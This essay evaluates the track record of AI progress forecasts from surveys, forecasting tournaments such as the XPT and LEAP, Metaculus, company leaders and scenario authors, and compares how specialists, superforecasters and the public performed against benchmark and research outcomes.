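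The forecasts for mathematics now look far too late. According to Grace and colleagues, the 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to prove publishable theorems in 22 years and solve a famous open problem in 27, which points to 2045 and 2050. In November 2026, Zvi reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is a Millennium Prize problem and therefore one of the examples the organisers had in mind. If the proof is correct, a result of the kind forecast for 2050 came 24 years early.

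This proof may not satisfy either milestone on a strict reading. One requires AI to solve an open problem "without more input from humans", and a person shares the credit for this proof. The other requires AI to prove publishable theorems routinely and to choose which theorems to prove. But these details can hardly explain an error of two decades.

The Putnam contest is easier, because its problems have known solutions. Grace and colleagues mention that a Google DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard at another contest, the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2024. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis can presumably match the best students at the Putnam. If so, the 2016 forecast of 2051 was at least 25 years too late, and the 2022 forecast of 2027 was close.

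The 2023 respondents also expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems. The order now seems reversed, at least if Zvi is right that AI's prose is still remarkably bad, although a book can sell well without good prose.

The 2023 respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do several tasks by 2028, including building a payment website from scratch, fine-tuning an existing language model, and composing a song that passes for a popular musician's. That date is still two years away, so none of these three forecasts can have proved too early yet. Current coding systems can probably do the first two tasks, which would make 2028 too late, but to confirm this a grader would have to find a case in which nobody helped the system after giving it the task.

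### Specialists with no one to compare them to

The respondents' successes and failures are weaker evidence of what specialists know than they seem, because the organisers assigned the tasks at random. A researcher who worked on computer vision might have had to forecast poker or laundry. Specialists in each task might have done better, and would at least have been more likely to know that Pluribus had already won at poker.

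Individual respondents also disagreed widely. When the organisers asked in 2023 about the chance that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by 2043, the middle half of the answers ranged from 30% to 90% (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The median forecast can therefore be accurate even when many individual forecasts are not.

Above all, nobody asked people in another profession the same 32 questions at the same time. Alexander doubts that most journalists, technology executives or history teachers would have said in 2016 that AI would be writing school essays in 2023, but he has no answers from them to check. Levermore wanted forecasts from political pundits and professional forecasters for comparison. Without such forecasts, we can't tell whether the researchers' Brier score of 0.21 is much better than other people's or slightly worse.

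The 2016 respondents expected success too soon on games and laundry, but on language, code and mathematics they and their successors mostly expected it too late, in some cases by decades. This matters for the claim that computer scientists expect too much because they know too little about the brain. If learning more neuroscience had persuaded them to name later dates for everything, their forecasts for games and laundry would have improved, but those for language, code and mathematics would have got worse.

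## Tournaments: AI specialists against trained forecasters

Forecasting tournaments allow a comparison that the AI Impacts surveys did not, because people with different backgrounds answer the same questions at the same time and the organisers score everyone by the same rule. In the most direct test so far, AI specialists and superforecasters predicted in 2022 how AI would perform over the next few years. Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Across all the subjects in the tournament, though, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate.

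### What earlier research led people to expect

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that specialists were no better at forecasting events in their own field than well-informed people from outside it. Simple rules that assumed the recent rate of change would continue did better than nearly all the forecasters. Undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did clearly worse than the experts, so knowledge seemed to help up to a modest level and add little after that.

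Tetlock then helped lead the Good Judgment Project, a team in a 2011–2015 tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of mostly geopolitical events, and the project named the most accurate of them superforecasters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts them at 1.5% of the volunteers, who were already a self-selected group. When researchers combined the forecasts within each group, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.146, a quarter lower than the regular forecasters' 0.195. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead separated events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as regular forecasters did at 60 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

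According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), people who forecast extremely well in one domain don't necessarily do so in another. Superforecasters therefore may not beat AI specialists on questions about AI, even though this research suggests they would.

Experience may also help forecasters more in AI than it did in Tetlock's study. Daniel Kahneman had long studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters whose quick decisions were usually good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions under which experience produces skill. The environment must contain regular patterns, and people must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess meets both conditions, while predicting which governments will survive the next ten years meets neither.

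People who write down forecasts of AI benchmark scores can learn from their errors, because scores on many tests have risen along fairly steady trends and new results appear every few months. Most AI researchers don't write down such forecasts. They get feedback on whether their own models work, but building a working model is a different skill from predicting what the whole field will achieve. There is no feedback yet on forecasts of human-level AI itself.

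Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran a benchmark forecasting contest from 2021 to 2023 that shows how feedback might affect accuracy. At first, AI experts and superforecasters both expected far too little progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Sarma and colleagues report that by the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters still expected too little progress. Perhaps the researchers learned more from their first errors because they knew how the models worked. The difference could also be luck, since it comes from only two years of one contest.

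### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or threats to humanity in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes these experts as mostly staff of universities, research laboratories and think tanks.

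Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions online in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and everyone could argue and revise again. The organisers rewarded accuracy and also gave prizes for good written arguments. People typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, so their forecasts were more considered than the quick guesses people give in an e-mailed survey.

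By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical member of the most accurate group would rank only at about the 57th percentile of the least accurate group.

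A sample of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. This resembles Tetlock's older finding. Being well informed or practised made a large difference, but which one hardly mattered. Tetlock, the institute's chief scientist, made his name partly through superforecasters, so the institute had no obvious motive to find that they only tied with the experts.

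### The four AI tests

The two groups did differ on AI. The organisers asked about three benchmarks: MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). They also asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025.

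The table shows the probability each group gave to each outcome that occurred. The Brier scores were calculated for this report from those percentages, with each outcome treated as a yes-or-no event that occurred.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
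| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| IMO gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

For the IMO, the experts' score is (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84 and the superforecasters' is (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95. A forecast of 50%, which requires no knowledge of AI or mathematics, would have scored 0.25. The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, but anyone who relied on either group would have been unprepared for the result.

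These results count against the claim that training in computer science makes people expect too much of AI. If it did, superforecasters, most of whom don't have that training, should have been closer to the truth than the AI specialists, but they were further from it on all four tests. The tournament had no separate group of neuroscientists, so it can't show how they would have done.

The number of AI specialists who answered the benchmark questions may also have been very small. Only five answered one of the tournament's other AI questions, and nine answered another, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* If the numbers were similar for the benchmark questions, inviting a few different specialists could have changed the experts' median forecasts considerably.

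### Specialist knowledge or specialist optimism

The climate questions suggest another possible explanation for the experts' lead on AI, which is that they tend to predict faster progress than the superforecasters do. On hydrogen and carbon removal, both groups predicted too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

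Specialists in both fields expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI specialists may have known something useful, such as how reliably larger models had outperformed smaller ones. Or people who work on a technology may tend to be optimistic about it, and so look well informed whenever it advances quickly. AI Impacts described a selection effect that would produce this pattern, in which optimists about a field are more likely to enter it.

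Questions on which AI specialists expected *less* progress than superforecasters would help to separate the two explanations. If the specialists were more accurate on those too, optimism couldn't be the reason. Such questions are hard to find. *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts and superforecasters mostly agree in the LEAP surveys, and that where they differ, the experts tend to expect more progress.

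### Simple rules and combined forecasts

Individual participants, whether superforecasters or experts, did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

The first kind of question can make a simple rule look better than it is. Suppose there are 30 questions about unlikely disasters, and none of the disasters happens. A rule of always forecasting 0% gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while a sensible person who always forecasts 5% gets 0.0025. If a single disaster had happened, the rule would have scored 1/30, or about 0.033, and the person about 0.0325, which is slightly better. The rule beats the person only if none of the disasters happens in those three years.

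On the AI tests, however, a forecast of no change would have done worst, because scores rose faster than either group expected. Extrapolating the existing trend is a stronger baseline. In Epoch AI's survey about AI's progress during 2025, the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. After reading the reasons given by a few dozen respondents, the survey's organiser thought one main cause of the error was that they had described how hard the test was without extrapolating its trend.

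Some XPT teams considered the recent trend but discounted it. According to Hadshar's summary, some argued that predictions of advanced AI arriving soon relied too much on the recent past and too little on the longer view. Others pointed to the poor record of past forecasts of advanced AI, including Ray Kurzweil's. The recent past turned out to be a better basis for forecasting AI after 2022, although giving weight to long-run frequencies is usually good practice and probably serves superforecasters well on coups and elections.

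The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median removes errors that differ from person to person, such as one forecaster's overcaution and another's overconfidence, but not errors that nearly everybody makes, which is why a group of practised forecasters could still give a forecast of 2.3% for the IMO.

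### From short-run scores to distant dates

The same participants also forecast human-level AI. They estimated when one system would first be able to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the nine AI specialists' was 2046. The superforecasters also gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and a 20.5% chance that he would by 2050. The five AI specialists who answered that question gave 9% and 46%.

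In the small 2022 sample, the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts differed by 14 years. Four years later the gap had vanished or even reversed, since LEAP's superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than its experts did. The two surveys used different people and definitions, so they don't prove that superforecasters changed their minds. But LEAP also asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological impact. The superforecasters' average started lower and rose by 0.39 levels, while the experts' rose by 0.20, the Forecasting Research Institute reports.

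Trained forecasters also disagree with each other. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. Three months earlier, the XPT superforecasters had settled on 1% for the Bostrom question. The thirtyfold difference is striking, even though ChatGPT came out in between and Samotsvety's definition, which centred on a Turing test, was probably easier to meet.

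Debate did not bring the XPT's groups together on these questions. For the date of advanced AI, the spread of the superforecasters' answers shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among the AI specialists grew by 35%. On the Bostrom question, the specialists' spread tripled, although there were only five of them, so one person changing their mind could have caused that. The superforecasters' agreement is not necessarily a good sign, because the answers of thirty people who have discussed a question for months are no longer independent.

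Both groups also gave inconsistent forecasts about the distant future. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked how likely it was that the world economy would, in some year, grow to more than 115% of its previous peak, one proposed sign of transformative AI. The superforecasters' median was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. The AI specialists' median was 15% by 2070 but 5% by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so at least some people in each group must have been inconsistent. The discrepancy was larger among the specialists, which makes it hard to believe that their knowledge had given them a settled picture of the next 75 years.

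The institute checked whether participants who did best on the short-range questions held different views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, which might have shown whose long-range forecasts to trust. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not lean consistently towards higher or lower estimates.

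This result is better evidence against a strong link than against a weak one, because 38 questions measure a person's skill imprecisely. Suppose only 30% of the variation in people's scores reflects lasting skill, and the true correlation between skill and some belief is 0.2. The observed correlation would then be about 0.2 × √0.3, or 0.11. With 169 people, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.15 to be significant, so the institute would usually miss this one. The result also concerns risk rather than dates, although Epoch AI's survey found no clear link for dates either.

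More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including the one about whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so if it happens, it would be considerable evidence in the specialists' favour. If it doesn't, the result would barely distinguish the two groups, because the specialists gave that outcome 91% and the superforecasters 99%.

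### LEAP's early results

Results on a few questions already give some idea of the LEAP panel's accuracy. In November and December 2025 the organisers asked how well the best AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

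The size of this error is less certain than its direction. A reader commented under the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, and the score of a model that solves a third of such problems on average has a standard error of about 12 points on a set this small. The gap between 14% and 33% is therefore only about 1.6 standard errors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025, which would correspond to eight problems out of 15. If that is right, bad luck with the problem set can't explain the error.

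In spring 2026 the organisers asked for forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's forecast for December.

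The experts' and superforecasters' answers imply that the horizon would double about every seven months. Todd, who is on the panel, predicted 6 hours, which implies a doubling about every four months. Whatever the final figure, this result is nearly useless for judging whether background predicts accuracy, because the two groups' forecasts, 3.4 and 3.5 hours, are practically the same.

Todd's review covers other LEAP questions. He had predicted that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panellists predicted a lower score, but the best AI had reached 94% by September. Most panellists also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most and that AI experts did somewhat better, the same order as in the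 XPT. His ranking is less reliable than a full scoring of the panel, because his own forecasts were among the more optimistic and he chose which questions to discuss.

But some of the most AI-focused forecasters overestimated 2025 progress on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. Kokotajlo, for example, did worst on RE-Bench because he predicted too much progress, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

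### Metaculus on AI and on everything else

Metaculus has a much longer scored record. The forecaster Vasco Grilo collected 1,373 of its yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, and compared its forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession. Alexander reports that the forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points over all questions and by 0.88 on AI questions. The improvement on AI was therefore 70% as big as the overall improvement, though he describes it as about half as big.

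Even this difference needn't mean that AI is harder to forecast. Alexander mentions that Metaculus may have chosen harder questions about AI than about other subjects, or that its users may know more about those other subjects. The rule may also have done better on the AI questions, which would leave less room to improve on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question, so that forecasters who answered different questions can be compared fairly and a poor score on a hard question counts less against them. The figures of 0.88 and 1.25 include no such adjustment.

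Metaculus's forecasts of general AI have also been unstable. Its date on the easier of its two main questions began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years before falling sharply in April 2022, when Google published results for a larger model, PaLM. Several users said at the time that PaLM had only confirmed what earlier research predicted. One top-ranked forecaster called the community "wildly out of line with progress in the field beforehand". If the later dates were about right, some of the earlier ones were wrong by 25 years, although many of the same skilled people made both.

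### Several questions, one trend

The superforecasters' defeats on the XPT's four AI questions are related. Similar systems took all four tests, and they improved for similar reasons, as companies trained larger language models with more computing power and better methods. A forecaster who underestimates how fast language models improve will therefore forecast too low on mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

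How much these results should move a reader's opinion depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that the specialists and the superforecasters are equally likely to be the better guide to AI. The specialists gave the IMO result 3.7 times as much probability (8.6% against 2.3%), so that result alone makes the odds 3.7 to 1 in their favour. The ratios for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. If the four outcomes were independent, the reader could multiply the ratios to get odds of about 65 to 1. If a single trend decided all four, they count as one event, and the odds should stay at around 3 to 1.

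Four questions with partly correlated errors provide more information than one question but less than four independent ones, and a standard formula gives a rough estimate of how much. If the errors on *n* questions have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average is only as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.8, four questions are equivalent to 4/3.4, or about 1.2, independent questions, and a hundred are equivalent to only 1.25. With a correlation of 0.5, four are equivalent to 1.6.

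Nobody has measured the correlation for these questions, though it is certainly below 1, because forecasters in 2025 were about right on some benchmarks and badly wrong on Cybench. Still, LEAP's results don't add much independent evidence. Todd attributes his errors on several of the questions mainly to one uncertainty. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

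If AI progress slows sharply before 2030, the superforecasters could outperform the specialists on most of the XPT's AI questions that resolve that year because of their caution. That reason would be as narrow as the one that made the specialists look better in 2025.

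## Recent public predictions graded

Heads of AI companies don't usually enter forecasting tournaments, so the main evidence of their accuracy is their public predictions. Since 2025, several writers have graded public predictions about AI and reached conflicting conclusions. Todd concluded in October 2026 that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. In a yearly review on the forum LessWrong, jessicata concluded that forecasters had mostly overestimated progress in their predictions about 2025. They graded different predictions, so both could be right.

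### Todd's comparison

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing AI companies' hype. He joined the LEAP panel that August.

In Todd's ranking, AI experts underestimated progress less than superforecasters and the public did, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He thinks that when leaders promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

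| Question | Other forecasters | Todd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 14% (LEAP experts) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised AI revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for all leading companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |
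| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | 7% chance by December 2027 | Apparently September 2026 |

The researchers' date of 2054 comes from the December 2024 AI Impacts survey. The result in the last row is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians may need several years to validate. Even if they reject it, the Riemann hypothesis proof that Zvi reported in November would mean 2054 was far too late. That proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

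Todd scores the forecasts by comparing them with the results. For his own, he also checks whether the result fell within the range he had given. It did for three of his five formal forecasts, and the other two were much too low. If he meant each range to have an 80% chance of containing the result, a well-calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer out of five about a quarter of the time, so his score is weak evidence about his calibration. Two of the three successes are also provisional, because the questions about the time horizon and revenue don't resolve until the end of 2026.

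One mistake he admits to is reading benchmark scores on the wrong scale. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so an advance of the same size would later take the score from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects it to reach only 12% will soon be far behind. He says he had corrected this mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

The ranking of superforecasters, experts and the public is the most reliable part of the comparison, because LEAP asked all three the same questions. Company leaders chose what to predict and seldom gave a probability. Whether they were only slightly too optimistic also depends on how their errors grow with the length of the forecast. Something promised in six months that takes 18 is a year late, but it has also taken three times as long as promised. If leaders' forecasts are usually up to a year late, "AGI in three years" means three to four years,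 but if things usually take up to three times as long as leaders predict, it means three to nine. Only the short forecasts have expired, so we can't yet tell which estimate is closer.

### Expired claims by Musk and Amodei

In 2024 Musk predicted that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." jessicata marked this "mostly false" and added that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to evaluate. A system can beat nearly everyone at one task and fail at another that most people find easy, and Musk did not say which tasks counted. Late in 2024 he also said that AI would "100%" exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Unlike "probably," 100% leaves no room for error, and it gets the worst possible Brier score if the event doesn't happen.

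Amodei's claim is more specific but more disputed. He made it at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). As jessicata quotes it, he said, "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code." The six-month deadline was September 2025. The verdict was "False in the relevant sense", with a note that the number of lines was not a relevant measure.

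A reader objected that lines are a fairly natural way to measure an amount of code. The two then discussed several possible meanings:

- **All lines written anywhere.** jessicata rejected this because anyone can write a short script that produces enormous numbers of useless lines.
- **Code merged into the products of large technology companies.** jessicata thought this much closer to a sensible measure, and expected that AI's share was below 90%.
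- **Economically useful code.** The reader preferred this, because Amodei had been talking about jobs.
- **Code written at Anthropic.** The reader linked to an evaluation that found the claim false even there. But AI's share might be higher at companies that write more routine programs, so this is not necessarily the most generous meaning.

AI's share of the code can vary greatly depending on which lines are counted. Suppose programmers write 10,000 lines of a product and AI writes 20,000, plus 200,000 lines of tests that the company then deletes. AI has written 67% of the product but 96% of all the lines. The reader eventually agreed that Amodei was probably wrong, though not necessarily by much.

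Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 will raise a similar problem. The company described abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Another of jessicata's readers pointed out that this could mean doing what a laureate does in a few days, which is much easier than making a discovery that takes a laureate years. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* states the forecast more precisely and gives that version about a 6% chance. If that version fails, Anthropic can still say it meant something else.

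### Which predictions a grader picks

jessicata graded 11 predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct, and nine were false or probably false, though one of the nine was close. Eight of the nine had expected too much of AI. In one, a social media user had said that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of tasks by the end of 2025. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted AI's advance in mathematics in July 2025. Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy", but Todd now names Schmidt as one of the few who expected the advance. Marcus's background in cognitive science was the same in both cases, but he judged one well and the other badly.

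As jessicata acknowledges, people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to think AI will soon be impressive. LEAP also surveys people who would never post a prediction, which partly explains why its typical forecasts were too low while the public ones were too high.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is even more selective, because the site records the "loudest" predictions. Five of its 11 forecasts had settled by September 2026, and only Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet on an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four misses included Musk's and Amodei's claims and a 2016 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who thought that deep learning would obviously outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them.

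The site counted Hinton's forecast as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. His advice to stop training them would certainly have been harmful, but his forecast was about what the technology would be able to do, not about employment. Hospitals could keep hiring radiologists even if software read scans better, for example because radiologists also do other work. The verdict may still be right, but showing that would require comparing radiologists' accuracy with the software's.

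Lists of expired predictions also favour people who name late dates. In 2024, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025, and jessicata marked this false. If the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, AI solved one about nine months after his deadline, and the AI researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late. A list of predictions that expired in 2025 would not include the researchers' forecast.

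### AI 2027, graded by its authors

*AI 2027* made many short-range predictions in April 2025, partly so that they could be checked later. A detailed scenario is unlikely to come true in every respect. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are still valuable for thinking through what might happen.

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means exactly on pace. Its overall estimate was about 0.65. If progress continued at that rate, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

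The figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. A simple average of all 15 gives 0.75, and the median is 0.84. The group averaged by category, so that computing power counted only once, and got 0.58 to 0.66. It published this less flattering result as its headline figure, which makes this part of the grading more credible.

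Coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace the group had meant to predict, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph it published, which contained an error. Anyone who relied on that graph in April 2025 got the less accurate forecast. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion, while its valuation was behind. One of the authors explained in a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts that the 80% score critics had cited for revenue was an average of the revenue and valuation scores.

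Three reviews of a single prediction show how much discretion graders have. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025:

- AI Futures Project started from 72% and counted a best score of 74.5%. This is 2.5 of the expected 13 points, or 19% of the rise.
- *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* started from about 65% and counted 75%, which is half of the expected 20 points.
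- *Checking in on AI-2027* counted a score of 82% from late September, a month after the deadline, and called the prediction remarkably close.

The people who made the prediction gave it the harshest of the three grades. Self-grading is not always so strict. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, reviews forecasts that Kokotajlo made in 2021 about the years to 2026. It says "He got it all right" but then lists several errors. The wave of AI propaganda he had predicted never came, and American limits on chip exports and AI's victory at the board game Diplomacy both came in 2022, earlier than he had predicted.

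Assessments of *AI 2027* have also changed over time. In October 2026, Todd put the pace at 70–90%, citing the group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The group had changed its own dates very little in that update. Less than three months later, it thought one important part of the scenario was ahead of schedule.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this implies AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which the scenario reaches five months later. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. They now expect an AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers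 to arrive in 2027.

The figure of 65% of the predicted pace summarised many quantities, while the five-month lead concerns only how much AI speeds up AI research, so the two don't show that the whole scenario moved ahead of schedule. METR could estimate that speedup only roughly, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

### The State of AI Report's 69 forecasts

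The *State of AI Report* has ended each edition since 2018 with predictions for the following year, which it grades in the next edition. By 2026 it had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses (State of AI Report, 2026). A prediction might be a partial hit if the event happened but its size differed from the forecast, or if a different company led the predicted trend.

| Forecasts | Partial hits count as misses | Partial hits get half credit | Partial hits count as hits |
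|---|---|---|---|
| All 69 | 48% | 57% | 67% |
| The 10 made in 2025 | 20% | 45% | 70% |

The forecasters did as well in 2025 as in 2023 and 2024 if partial hits count as hits, but 2025 was their worst year if partial hits count as misses. They publish a reason for every verdict and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits.

A hit rate alone can't show whether they are good forecasters. They point out that many of their predictions are about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison. If each event had a 20% chance of happening, picking such events at random would produce about 14 hits on average, and 33 would be excellent. If each had a 60% chance, the average would be about 41, and 33 would be poor. They would need to publish a probability with each prediction to show which is closer to the truth.

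Up to the 2024 edition, they scored 75% on companies' products and behaviour and 38% on both geopolitics and investment, with half credit for partial hits. This could be because they know more about the technology than about governments and deals. But only four forecasts were about geopolitics, so one more hit would have raised that score to 63%, the same as for AI research.

The authors found that their failed predictions were usually wrong about timing "more than direction". In 2018 they predicted that access to chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. They still think a strict deadline is right, because without one a forecast can't be wrong about timing.

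Grading the timing of a forecast as well as its direction matters even more for human-level AI, because almost everyone in the debate expects AI to improve and disagrees mostly about when. If graders gave credit for direction alone, a forecast of AGI by 2027 would count as a success even if AGI arrived in 2060.

Some disputes about near misses are about what the forecaster was counting. In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leo do?*, a review from March 2026, called this his clearest miss because the best figure at the time was $60 billion. A reader replied that it was still early and that being wrong by less than a factor of two wasn't bad. By Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July, but Anthropic alone was at about $65 billion in September.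 The forecast was therefore almost exactly right for the two companies combined but clearly wrong for any single company.

### Benchmarks and real work

Most of the evidence that forecasters were too cautious comes from benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam instead uses records of work inside AI companies. After adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. For OpenAI's tasks, estimates derived from METR's tests are 33 times higher, at nearly nine hours.

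Part of the gap comes from how METR measures the length of a task. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster, which would reduce the gap from 33-fold to about threefold. The rest might come from a real weakness of AI in messy work, or from staff giving AI different kinds of tasks from those in the tests.

LEAP panellists who forecast a time horizon of three hours guessed too low for METR's tests. The same figure would have been about 11 times too high as a forecast of the work AI could do at OpenAI. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes a related complaint about the better-known version of METR's measure, which requires success only half the time and covers only software.

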